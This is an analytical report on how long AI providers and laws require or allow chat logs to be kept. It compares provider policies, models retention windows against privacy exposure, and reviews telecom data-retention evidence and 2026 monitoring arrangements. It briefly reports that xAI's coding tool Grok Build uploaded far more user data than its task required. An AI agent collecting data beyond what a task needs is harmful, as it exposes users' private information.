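China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs of how systems run and of security events for at least six months, but it doesn't explicitly require them to keep the text of every chat. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers from unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that could identify a user. A provider that discovers illegal use must keep the relevant records and report the use. Under separate labelling rules, a provider that gives a user AI-generated content without a visible label must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

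Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies to keep their computer system logs for a rolling 180 days and to report incidents within six hours. Its directions cover system logs in general and don't mention conversation text.

India's newer data protection rules go further by requiring companies to keep personal data, associated traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, so that the government can request them for certain purposes. The requirement takes effect in May 2027 under the timetable published with the rules in November 2025. Read literally, it covers any chat containing personal data, even one the user has deleted. It is the clearest exception to the general pattern, and a provider serving both India and the EU will probably need separate retention rules for each.

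### Statutory periods

| Law | Who is bound | What record | How long | Full text of ordinary chats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies handling data of people in the EU | All personal data | No longer than the purpose requires | Sets a limit, not a duty to keep |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs they control | At least 6 months, once the duty applies | Not explicitly |
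| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Organisations using high-risk systems | Automatic event logs they control | At least 6 months, once the duty applies | Not explicitly |
| US child-protection reporting law | Online providers that file a report | The report's contents and related files | 1 year | No |
| US Stored Communications Act | Providers that receive a government preservation request | Existing records covered by the request | 90 days, renewable for 90 | No |
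| US securities record-keeping rule | Brokers and dealers | Business communications | 3 years | Only if the chat counts as one |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports | No period for chats | No |
| California and New York companion-chatbot laws | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis-referral counts in California | No period for chats | No |
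| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | At least 6 months | Not explicitly |
| China's labelling rules | Providers supplying unlabelled AI content | Log of recipients | At least 6 months | No |
| India's CERT-In directions | Companies and service providers | Computer system logs | 180 days | Not explicitly |
| India's data protection rules | Companies that decide how to use personal data | Personal data, traffic data and processing logs | At least 1 year, from May 2027 | Yes, on a literal reading, if they contain personal data |

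## What the main providers keep, and for how long

The law rarely fixes how long a company may keep ordinary chats, so providers usually set their own periods. Google keeps a temporary chat with its Gemini assistant for 72 hours and a saved one for 18 months by default. The Chinese company DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account. The most common period is 30 days, which is sometimes a delay before erasure and sometimes how long a provider deliberately stores chats to catch misuse.

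### Consumer chats

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral AI keep a saved chat until the user deletes it. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The older version of Microsoft's consumer Copilot app also keeps chats for 18 months by default. Microsoft released a new version in August 2026, and its article on that version's chat history doesn't give a retention period.

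Most providers allow themselves up to 30 days to erase a chat after a user deletes it. xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) gives this period for both deleted chats and "Private Chat" conversations. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) gives no specific deadline, and the company's help page mentions only a "short grace period". DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lets users delete their chat history but doesn't specify how soon the company erases its own copy.

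| Provider and policy date | Saved chat | Deleted chat | Temporary chat | Stated reasons for keeping text longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (in force November 2026) | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Security, legal duties, chats already de-identified |
| Anthropic, Claude (undated) | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (stated for work accounts) | Law, disputes, misuse |
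| Google, Gemini (October 2026) | 18 months by default | No number; reviewed copies stay up to 3 years | 72 hours | Security, fraud, abuse, legal and financial records |
| Microsoft, older Copilot app (undated) | 18 months by default | No number | No number | No list |
| xAI, Grok (May 2025) | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Safety, security, law, chats already de-identified |
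| DeepSeek (February 2026) | As long as the account exists | No number | No number | Law, contracts, legal claims, business interests |
| Mistral AI (November 2025) | Until the user deletes it | "Short grace period" | No number | Legal duties and proceedings |

Meta doesn't fit in the table because, as of 2025, its privacy policy gave no number of days for chats with its Meta AI assistant. The company decided case by case how long it needed the data.

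### Flagged, reviewed and training copies

Deleting a chat often doesn't delete the copies that providers make for other purposes. If a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

| Copy | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
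|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged text | Up to 2 years | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Classifier score | Up to 7 years if flagged | No number | No number |
| Chat read by a human reviewer | No separate period | Up to 3 years | No number |
| Chat attached to user feedback | 5 years | Up to 3 years | No number |
| Copy kept for training | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Up to 3 years if reviewed | Up to 3 years for early ChatGPT |

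OpenAI gave the last figure to the Canadian regulators. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI publish no separate figure for any of these copies.

Users can lengthen storage without meaning to. When Gemini's "Keep activity" setting, which saves chats to the account, is off, Google normally keeps a chat for 72 hours. But if the user sends feedback on an answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats and can keep them for up to three years. At Anthropic, once a user turns on the training setting, the five-year retention period applies to new chats and any old chats they resume.

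Google may also keep temporary chats for longer than 72 hours. It may have people review them to protect its service and the public, and it states no exemption for temporary chats from its three-year retention period for reviewed chats.

### Business accounts and APIs

Workplace chat products usually keep conversations so that employees can return to them. OpenAI lets organisations on its Enterprise plan set a retention policy, and Microsoft lets the customer's administrators decide how long Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps conversations. Anthropic keeps saved chats in Claude for Work until someone deletes them. In all three products, how long conversations are kept depends more on the customer's settings than on the provider's default.

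API customers normally have their own records, so the provider has less reason to store the text for them. Most providers keep it for a while anyway to look for misuse:

| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged text | How a customer can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Approval for ZDR or a similar control |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 | ZDR agreement |
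| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period | No option listed |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged | Up to 90 days | A negotiated contract with Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not stored for automated review | A sample, for human reviewers | Approval for modified monitoring |
| xAI enterprise services | Up to 30 days after the session | No separate period | No option listed |
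| Mistral AI API | 30 days | No separate period | ZDR, if Mistral accepts the reason |

How long Google keeps prompts depends on which service the customer uses. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps everything a developer sends through the Gemini API for 55 days. On Google Cloud, it logs prompts to most of its own models only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google may therefore have no misuse log of a large company's prompt, even though it would keep the same prompt for 55 days if a hobbyist sent it through the Gemini API.

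Microsoft's main document on the subject doesn't specify a number of days. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's reply to a customer, puts the limit at 30 days. The xAI figure comes from the company's enterprise terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

The 30-day default covers only some of the data an API customer may leave with a provider. OpenAI's documentation lists 28 endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends different kinds of request. For 15 of them, including those for saved conversations, uploaded files and batches of requests, OpenAI keeps the data the feature needs until the customer deletes it. Mistral keeps text sent through its Agents API until the customer closes the account. A developer who uses one of these features can therefore cause data to be kept indefinitely, beyond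 the 30-day default, without the legal department knowing.

A ZDR contract doesn't solve this problem. None of those 15 OpenAI endpoints is eligible for ZDR, and they may still store data if a customer with such a contract uses them. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* excludes agents, saved conversations and uploaded files. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, even under a ZDR agreement.

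Anthropic automatically disables certain features of its coding agent, Claude Code, that need stored text when an organisation has zero data retention (ZDR). If a developer signs in with a personal account, the organisation's contract doesn't cover the session, so Anthropic offers administrators a setting that forces people to log in through the right organisation.

### Exceptions without an end date

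Nearly every provider reserves the right to keep text for longer when the law requires it. Providers have little control over this exception, which depends on courts and statutes, but they decide for themselves when a safety exception applies. OpenAI can extend its 30-day retention of API logs when this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". It doesn't limit the extension or promise to tell the customer about it.

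Anthropic does better by setting limits of two and seven years. But it adds that "in all cases" it may keep chats as necessary to combat violations of its rules, so it may keep flagged text for longer than two years.

DeepSeek's exceptions are the broadest. It may keep personal data when it has a "legitimate business interest", such as improving and developing its services. A company can almost always use more data to improve its product, so this exception could justify keeping nearly any chat. DeepSeek also stores the data in China, which may make it harder for users outside China to challenge how the company interprets its policy.

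OpenAI and xAI exempt chats from deletion if they have already de-identified them and separated them from the account, and neither company states when it will stop keeping them. Li's work on scientists' interviews suggests that someone may still be able to identify the person from the remaining text.

Mistral is more specific about the records it keeps for legal reasons. It keeps technical data about each connection for a year, a customer's name for five years after the account closes, and records of a privacy request for six years after the request. Its staff may open these records only to meet a legal duty or deal with a dispute. Mistral keeps the connection data about eleven months longer than ordinary API text, which it keeps for 30 days, so it can still tell when a customer used the service after the text is deleted.

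### One question through five routes

Suppose someone asks Claude about a relative's drug addiction on 1 December 2026. The table shows the latest date Anthropic could still have a copy of the text under its published retention periods, counted from that day. The dates rest on three assumptions: the free-account user deletes the chat that evening, nobody sends feedback, and incognito chats on free accounts follow the 30-day rule for work accounts.

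| Route | If no classifier flags it | If a classifier flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Free account, training off | 31 December 2026 | 1 December 2028 |
| Free account, training on | 1 December 2031, de-identified | 1 December 2031, de-identified |
| Incognito chat | 31 December 2026 | 1 December 2028 |
| Standard API call | 31 December 2026 | 1 December 2028 |
| ZDR contract | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2028 |

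A chat on the free account has no set deletion date if the person never deletes it. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down would extend storage to December 2031. Anthropic could keep the score of a flagged exchange until December 2033 for every route except the ZDR contract. It also keeps classifier results under ZDR, but the terms don't specify for how long.

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the provider keeps little or nothing from an unflagged exchange. But if a classifier flags the exchange as a violation, the provider can store the text for as long as it could store a flagged incognito chat from a free user. Neither the company nor the free user can predict with certainty what the classifier will flag. For example, it could mistakenly flag a question about addiction, even though such a question doesn't break Anthropic's rules.

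OpenAI's dates for an unflagged question are nearly the same. A deleted chat, a temporary chat and a standard API call could last until 31 December. Under ZDR, the numbers that OpenAI caches while processing a prompt could last until 2 December. OpenAI gives no final date for flagged text outside ZDR. A temporary Gemini chat would normally expire on 4 December 2026, but a copy seen by a human reviewer could last until December 2029.

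The example also applies only to Anthropic's ordinary models, because the most capable ones have stricter storage rules. Any of these dates could change if a court ordered the provider to keep the text.

### Changes since 2023

Most of the important changes have lengthened storage:

- **March 2023:** OpenAI stopped training on API data unless the customer opts in. This limited what it could do with stored text, but not how long it could store it.
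- **May 2024:** Mistral started keeping API text for 30 days, according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024).
- **November 2024:** Microsoft added AI review of prompts and answers to its description of abuse monitoring. Software could now do some of the checking without storing text for a person to read.
- **2025:** A court order temporarily stopped OpenAI from deleting many chats on its usual schedule. Anthropic introduced its five-year period for users who let it train on their chats, who had previously been under a 30-day rule.
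- **2025 to 2026:** Google Cloud tripled its limit for flagged prompts. In September 2025 Google still gave 30 days, and by November 2026 it gave 90.
- **July 2026:** xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, promised to delete all the user data it had received so far, after its coding tool Grok Build uploaded far more than it needed. In one test reported in Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes.

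The Grok Build case shows that comparisons of retention periods leave out how much text each provider collects. Two providers can both delete text after 30 days even though one has collected thousands of times as much.

### The reasons providers give

Google gives the most specific explanation for its retention period, which is 72 hours for temporary chats. It uses the last 24 hours of a temporary chat as context for its answers, and keeps the chat for 72 hours in case a system fails. This explains why Google needs to store the chat, but not why it needs three days rather than two.

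Other providers mostly state a purpose and a retention period without explaining why the purpose requires that period. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* cites "safety purposes" for keeping chats for 30 days, and Mistral says it keeps data to "monitor abuse". Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which sets out the rules for its most capable models, adds that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. That is a reason to keep some history, but it would support 20 or 60 days equally well.

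None of these documents includes data to support the retention period it gives, so customers have to trust that the period is justified. A provider could publish such data without revealing how its classifiers work. For example, it could report how many of the accounts it banned would have escaped a ban if it had deleted logs after a week, or how often investigators opened text more than 20 days old.

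Google's retention periods are hard to explain by risk alone. On Google Cloud, Google keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use other companies' most capable models, which it singles out for stricter monitoring. It keeps everything sent through the ordinary Gemini API for 55 days, though one would expect the riskier models to have the longer period. Google may have reasons for the difference, such as knowing less about Gemini API users, but it doesn't give them. The 90-day limit for flagged prompts is easier to understand, since an investigation can take time and the rule affects fewer people.

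Some retention choices seem to follow the risk of misuse. OpenAI keeps no content for abuse monitoring when a customer uses its API to transcribe a recording. A recorded medical appointment can be as private as anything a person types, but transcription is of little use to an attacker, so OpenAI has less to look for.

The 30-day period for erasing a deleted chat probably has a different origin. A provider needs time to remove copies from several systems, and the GDPR normally gives companies one month to respond to an erasure request. That deadline would explain why so many providers chose 30 days for deletion, but it has no bearing on how long they need to keep text to catch an attacker.

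## Choosing how long to keep each kind of record

Providers don't publish figures to support their retention periods, so anyone choosing a period has to rely on assumptions and evidence from neighbouring fields. A short calculation shows which assumptions matter most.

### The value and cost of one more day

An incident's discovery lag is the time from the harmful conversation to the start of the investigation. Coverage, written C(*W*), is the share of incidents whose lag is no longer than the retention window *W*. If investigators start work on 70 of every 100 incidents within 30 days, C(30) is 70%. The log has to last only until they start, as long as the provider then stops deleting the relevant records. For a campaign that lasts weeks, the lag starts at the earliest relevant conversation.

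Exposure is the amount of text in storage at any time, or the daily volume multiplied by the retention period *W*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, keeping messages for 30 days means storing 75 billion at a time, and keeping them for two years means storing about 1.8 trillion.

Each further day adds the same amount of text but usually less coverage than the day before. The best window is the one at which the expected safety benefit of a further day has fallen to the expected harm. Suppose a provider has *N* incidents a year, a surviving log is worth *B* on average, and holding one more day's text causes expected harm of *H* a year. If c(*W*) is the coverage that the next day adds, the best window satisfies:

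*N* × *B* × c(*W*) = *H*

Suppose a provider has 100 incidents a year and each surviving log is worth $100,000. The provider has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and each day's worth of stolen text would do $10 million of harm. *H* is then $100,000, so keeping logs for one more day is worthwhile only if it adds at least one percentage point of coverage. These amounts are invented, and a real provider would also have to include the harm from lawsuits, staff access and a sale of the company.

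European law contains a similar idea. In Germany's debate over storing IP addresses, Wollenschläger argues in *Stellungnahme IP-Adressen* that the legal limit of what is "absolutely necessary" matters mainly because longer storage brings less and less additional benefit.

### How much depends on the slowest cases

Suppose that half of all incidents come to light within 14 days. That still leaves open how long the other half take. In an exponential distribution, an undiscovered incident has the same chance of discovery every day, and C(*W*) = 1 − 2^(−*W*/14). In a lognormal distribution, some incidents stay hidden for very long periods. Its formula is C(*W*) = Φ(ln(*W*/14)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the spread. With σ = 2, the two assumptions give:

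| Window | Stored text, compared with 30 days | Coverage, exponential | Coverage, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.23 times | 29% | 36% |
| 30 days | 1 | 77% | 65% |
| 90 days | 3 times | 99% | 82% |
| 6 months | 6 times | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 2 years | 24 times | Practically 100% | 98% |
| 7 years | 85 times | Practically 100% | 99.5% |

If lags are exponential, a provider that goes from 90 days to two years stores eight times as much text for about one more point of coverage. With the long tail, it gains roughly 15 points. The best window therefore depends heavily on the tail:

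| Coverage the next day must add | Best window, exponential | Best window, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 32 days | 20 days |
| 0.1 points | 79 days | 115 days |
| 0.01 points | 125 days | 446 days |

Whether a long tail of slow cases justifies longer storage depends on the drawbacks of keeping the record. When these are large, as for the text in the first row, the slow cases are spread too thinly over the following months to be worth waiting for, so the window should be shorter. The same tail can justify keeping a record for more than a year if the drawbacks are small.

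Outsiders can't tell which column applies to a particular provider. They couldn't tell even if the provider published its median lag, because both columns have the same median.

Counting incidents also treats them as equally serious. Suppose that 90% are ordinary incidents with a median lag of 12 days and 10% are slow ones with a median lag of 122 days, and that lags are exponential within each group. The overall median is still about 14 days, and a 30-day window covers 76% of incidents. But if each slow incident does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the incidents covered account for only 47% of the damage. With a 90-day window, they account for 68%.

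### How long network intruders go unnoticed

The assumed median of 14 days comes from computer security, where dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before someone notices. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that victims took about nine days to detect an intrusion themselves, but a median of 25 days to learn of one from an outsider. If the same holds for AI misuse, a provider that relies on tips needs to keep logs longer than one with good classifiers. If the median delay is 25 days, keeping logs for 30 days would probably cover little more than half of the cases.

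Mandiant's figures are also evidence against the exponential assumption. With a median of 14 days, an exponential distribution would put only about one intrusion in 400 beyond 122 days. But the median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans used false identities to get jobs as remote IT workers. Half of those cases lasted at least that long, so the exponential could be right only if the two kinds together made up less than about one in 200 of Mandiant's investigations. They must have been more common than that, because Mandiant says they were largely responsible for the rise in the overall median.

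That doesn't make σ = 2 correct. It would put 14% of intrusions beyond 122 days, and Mandiant's summary figures don't show whether that is too many.

Some of the longest intrusions used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and lasted 393 days on average. In many of these cases, Mandiant couldn't establish how the attackers got in because the victim's logs had expired. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) therefore advises companies to keep logs well beyond the standard 90 days.

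This advice is based only on coverage. It is sound for router logs, which contain few personal disclosures, but a provider that applied it to everyone's chats would be ignoring exposure.

Dwell time also differs from the lag a provider needs to know. It ends when the victim notices the intruder, which may be before or after an AI company learns that the intruder used its model. Mandiant sees only attacks that someone found and thought worth investigating, so its figures leave out undetected intruders. Dwell time can also change quickly. SecurityWeek puts the median at 146 days in 2015, and a retention window based on that year's figures would now be badly out of date.

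### The age of the telecom records that police use

The closest thing to a measured coverage curve comes from Germany's federal police, the BKA. American platforms report suspected child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes relevant reports to the BKA. A report may include the suspect's internet address, but only the telecom company can match the address to a customer, and only if it still has the record. Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, showed a parliamentary committee how many of 2022's 66,074 reports with an address could have led to a suspect under different storage periods. The figures, from Link (2023), in *Bedeutung der IP-Adresse in der Bekämpfung des sexuellen Missbrauchs von Kindern*, are:

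| Telecom storage | Reports covered |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 32.1% |
| 7 days | 76.3% |
| 14 days | 84.5% |
| 21 days | 88.4% |
| 26 days | 90.2% |

The median lag was a little over four days. An exponential distribution with that median would reach about 99% by day 26, so this distribution also had a long tail. The gain from each additional day still fell sharply, from about 15 percentage points on day 5 to less than 0.4 points on each of days 22 to 26.

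The BKA's actual results were worse than this curve suggests. Most of the large German telecom companies stored addresses for up to seven days, but when the BKA (2023) checked 1,000 reports by hand, the internet address led to a customer in only 41%. About 34% of the addresses had expired, as a paper from the Landtag Niedersachsen, a state parliament, confirms. Link's slides show that the companies could not match another 24%. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on how often stored records will be useful.

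When it also used phone numbers and email addresses, the BKA identified a suspect in 75% of the sample. Its president expects 95% if telecom companies have to store IP addresses for three months, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, but this is a forecast by an agency that wants the law.

AI providers should be careful about using this curve to decide how long to keep chat logs. Platforms find many abuse images automatically and report them quickly, but a campaign spread over dozens of chats may take much longer to recognise.

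German politicians have proposed keeping the same record for very different periods. A parliamentary motion proposed six months, and Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a civil-liberties group, objected that no independent research had linked the length of storage to success in investigations. A later bill, published by the Bundestag, proposed one month. The government's latest draft proposes three months (Stiftung Digitale Chancen, 2026).

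Under the EU's 2006 directive on telecom metadata, nine countries reported the age of the records their authorities requested in 2008. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive* (2011), 67% were under three months old, 86% under six months and 98% under a year. Internet data tended to be older when requested, with 56% under three months, 75% under six months and 93% under a year.

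Most countries told the Commission that older data was needed less often but could be crucial. Police tended to request it in organised crime and terrorism cases, where they had to trace months of planning, and when the data was held in another country.

These figures may understate the demand for older records, because police had little reason to request records that they knew the companies had deleted. A request also doesn't show that the data was useful. Finland did measure usefulness, and reported that the data was important or essential in 56% of 3,405 requests.

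### What Germany lost when its storage law fell

In March 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court annulled a law that had required telecom metadata to be stored for six months, which allowed researchers to look for harm from the law's absence. *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011) compared the share of crimes that police solved at different times and in different countries. The Federal Office of Justice commissioned the study from the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law. Switzerland, which had required storage for about a decade, did not solve a systematically larger share of crimes than Germany.

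Campaigners against storage used the study to argue that losing the law had left no gap in public security (AK Vorrat, *Criminologists*, 2012). *Der Spiegel* suggested that the Justice Ministry had got the report it wanted. The Max-Planck-Institut (2012) rejected that suggestion as a misreading of events.

The study is good evidence against the claim that police work collapses without stored metadata, but it couldn't have detected a small drop in solved crimes. Germany records roughly six million crimes a year, so 5,000 more unsolved cases would lower the share solved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers also acknowledged that they couldn't collect reliable statistics on failed requests in the time they had.

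A statement submitted to the Bundestag responds to the study by citing serious crimes in which traffic data gave police a lead or helped clear a suspect, though it isn't presented as an empirical investigation. The study and the statement can both be right, because stored records can decide a few serious cases without noticeably changing the national figures. The same may be true of chat logs.

### The missing figures for AI logs

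No AI provider appears to have published the age of the logs its investigators use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says only that effective detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time".

*Data input controls and audit*, an older Anthropic document, sets a 90-day limit on keeping business customers' prompts flagged as possibly breaking the company's rules. The limit is now two years, about eight times as long, and Anthropic has not published data that would explain the change.

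Most of the known lags in published AI incidents are longer than a month, which is a reason to expect a long tail. But the handful of known cases is too small to measure that tail, and the cases involve very different kinds of harm.

### A schedule for an imaginary provider

The imaginary provider runs a chatbot, an API and an agent. It keeps unflagged text for as long as each extra day adds at least one percentage point of coverage, which gives a window of 20 to 32 days.

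Flagged text may be worth keeping longer because there is less of it. Suppose that classifiers flag 2% of text, and that each flagged message would do five times as much harm if it leaked. A day's flagged text would then carry a tenth of the risk of a day's full traffic. If it were as useful to investigators as the full traffic, keeping it for another day would need to add only 0.1 points to be worthwhile, and the best window would be 79 to 115 days.

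If a day's metadata and scores carried a hundredth of the risk of a day's text, the same reasoning would support keeping them for 125 to 446 days. But they are less useful than text for explaining what happened, so the lower half of that range is more sensible for most of them.

| Record | Period | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged text | 30 days | Lets reviewers read what surrounds a flag | Shorter if scores or embeddings work nearly as well; longer if many serious cases surface in months two and three |
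| Flagged text that nobody has confirmed as a violation | 90 days | Small volume, but many false positives | Shorter if reviewers clear flags within days |
| Text of confirmed serious violations | 2 years | Few accounts, and victims or police may come forward late | Longer for an open case |
| Classifier scores | 6 months; 1 year if flagged | Shows slow accumulation without text | Shorter if old scores rarely affect a decision |
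| Metadata | 6 months | Links accounts and dates events | Shorter if investigators rarely use older records |
| Agent action records | 1 year for the list of actions; contents as for other text | Slow intrusions and planted instructions | Longer for agents that control money or critical systems |
| Logs of internal tests | Until the model is retired, plus 2 years | Useful for re-examination, with few users' secrets | Shorter for passages containing real people's data |

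Each retention period starts when the exchange takes place, except for confirmed violations, where it starts when the provider makes its decision. So if a user deletes an unflagged chat that is more than 30 days old, the safety reason for keeping it has already expired, and the provider needs only enough time to erase the copies.

The schedule covers copies kept for safety, while users decide how long to keep saved chats that they can still open. The 30-day rule therefore matters most for deleted chats, temporary chats and API traffic, where the safety log may be the provider's only remaining copy.

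**Unflagged text.** The 30-day window works only if the provider can suspend deletion for a suspicious account. When an account's flags pass the threshold for review, the provider should copy the account's previous 30 days of text into a case file and keep the copy for as long as it keeps flagged text. Reviewers can then see the ordinary-looking conversations around the flagged ones, while text from other accounts is still deleted after 30 days.

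The German government's April 2026 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung*, has a similar arrangement for telecom records. Prosecutors could order a company to preserve traffic data connected with a suspected crime for up to three months, and a court could extend this by up to three more. Most EU governments told the Commission in 2011 that such freezes couldn't replace general storage, because a freeze can't recover what a company has already deleted. This is an argument for having a general retention period, but it doesn't establish how long that period should be.

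If the zero-retention system that Axios described catches nearly as many attackers as reviewing stored text does, the provider could eventually cut its own 30-day retention window to a few days or to zero.

**Flagged text.** A flag alone is weak grounds for storing text for two years, because nearly all the flagged accounts in the earlier worked example were innocent. Ninety days gives staff time to review the flag and notice a pattern. If they clear the account, they can delete the extra copy immediately. If they ban it for a serious violation, two years is easier to justify, because they would be keeping much less innocent text and that period would have comfortably covered every lag in the published AI cases.

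**Scores and metadata.** Old scores help most with people who rarely use the service. Someone who sends five requests a day builds a history of 100 requests in 20 days, but someone who sends one a week needs almost two years. Keeping scores for two years to catch attackers who send one request a week would mean holding a long record of suspicion on everyone else, and such slow attackers are a lower priority.

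IP addresses lose some of their value before the six months are up. Police can use one to find a person only while the telecom company still has a record of which customer had it. After that, the AI provider can still use the address to link two accounts, which may be useful but is a weaker reason to keep it. A provider that rarely links accounts this way should delete addresses after three months.

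**Agent action records.** The list should contain the tool used, its target, the time, the permission relied on and a hash of the result. Storing the full result for a year would mean keeping every email and source file the agent read. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a copy of a file found elsewhere is the one the agent received, but can't use it to restore a file that nobody kept. If the lag for slow intrusions is exponentially distributed with a median of 122 days, one year covers about 87% of them. For agents that can move money or change critical systems, the provider or customer should also keep the full results for six months.

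For **internal tests**, the exposure term is close to zero, so the calculation sets almost no limit on how long to keep the logs. The provider should keep them while the model is in use and for two years after it is withdrawn. A newly discovered fault can prompt a search of all the model's old tests, and an investigation may begin after withdrawal.

### Thirty days, six months, two years and seven years

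Thirty days is a reasonable compromise for unflagged text, though nobody has shown that it is the right period. Under the assumptions here, it covers about two-thirds to three-quarters of incidents, but probably a smaller share of the damage from espionage. Twenty days would be about as easy to defend. If the provider overestimated the harm of storage by a factor of ten, the calculation would support about three or four months. Thirty days is too short for agent action records and confirmed violations.

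Six months is the retention period for metadata with the best outside evidence. It would have covered 86% of the telecom records that authorities requested in the nine EU countries, and Germany's Constitutional Court put it at the upper limit of what could be proportionate. Keeping unflagged text for six months would benefit safety by raising coverage about 25 points under either distribution. But it would multiply the stored text by six, and both the telecom figures and the court's limit concern metadata, which reveals much less than a conversation.

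Keeping unflagged text for two years is hard to justify. Compared with six months, it means storing four times as much text, but it adds almost nothing if lags are exponential and about eight percentage points if they have the assumed long tail. A two-year period suits the few accounts that a person has reviewed and found dangerous.

Anthropic's seven-year limit for keeping the scores of flagged exchanges has the weakest support. Even with the long tail, it adds only about two percentage points of coverage compared with a two-year limit, and by then the text behind the score may be gone. A provider may want to recognise a dangerous user who returns after a long time, but a short record of the ban and the reason for it would do that better than classifier scores.

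### The figures that would settle the periods

Providers should start by measuring how long after the earliest relevant exchange an investigation began. They could record this for every confirmed case, then publish the share that fell within 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days. Espionage, fraud and violence need separate figures, because combined figures would hide the slow cases.

A provider that deletes text after 30 days can still measure longer lags if it keeps metadata for longer, because the metadata shows when the account was active even after the text is gone. It should also count how often investigators looked for text and found that it had already been deleted. The EU's 2006 directive required governments to report both the age of the data requested and the number of requests that companies couldn't meet. Only nine countries supplied the full statistics for 2008 or 2009, partly because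 governments interpreted the categories differently, so providers would need to agree on definitions first.

Lag figures show when investigators started, but not whether old text helped them. To test that, a provider could hide everything more than 7, 14 or 21 days old from a second group of reviewers and count how many of their decisions differed from the first group's. It could run the same test by hiding unflagged text of any age. Finland used a simpler method, counting the requests rated important or essential, but the authorities themselves judged how useful the data had been.

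Providers could report privacy exposure by publishing how many people have text in the safety store and how much of that text exists nowhere else. Nobody can precisely measure the harm a leaked confession would do, but these numbers would at least show how many people bear the risk.

Telling the two distributions apart wouldn't take much data. In 50 confirmed cases, the exponential model predicts fewer than one lag of more than 90 days, while the long-tailed model predicts about nine. Anthropic probably already has enough cases from its 832 bans for malicious cyber activity.

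## Who holds the logs and who can read them

A provider that chooses to keep logs for 30 days must also decide whose computers store them and who can read them. Before the summer of 2026, business customers could either let the provider store their text or sign a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, under which the provider stored almost none. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built a third option, in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software scans it.

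### From the June rule to the November beta

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. The models were Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, even for customers who bought access through another company's cloud. A customer with ZDR had to turn on storage in each workspace where it wanted to use the new models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

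Some organisations refused the data retention requirement. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that a company may have to notify all its clients and update contracts when another supplier starts holding its data. In regulated industries, rules can also limit who may read material such as drug-safety reports.

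OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August as a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR.

The reversal was only partial. By default, Anthropic still keeps text from its most capable models for at least 30 days. These include Fable 5.2, which it added to the list on 9 November. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) exception covers eligible organisations' internal use of the Fable models, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

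The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's August Risk Report, which had called 30-day retention essential. Anthropic can reply that it trusts these customers and still checks each request as it arrives. But it also cites stolen credentials as a reason to examine many requests together, and a trusted bank's credentials can also be stolen.

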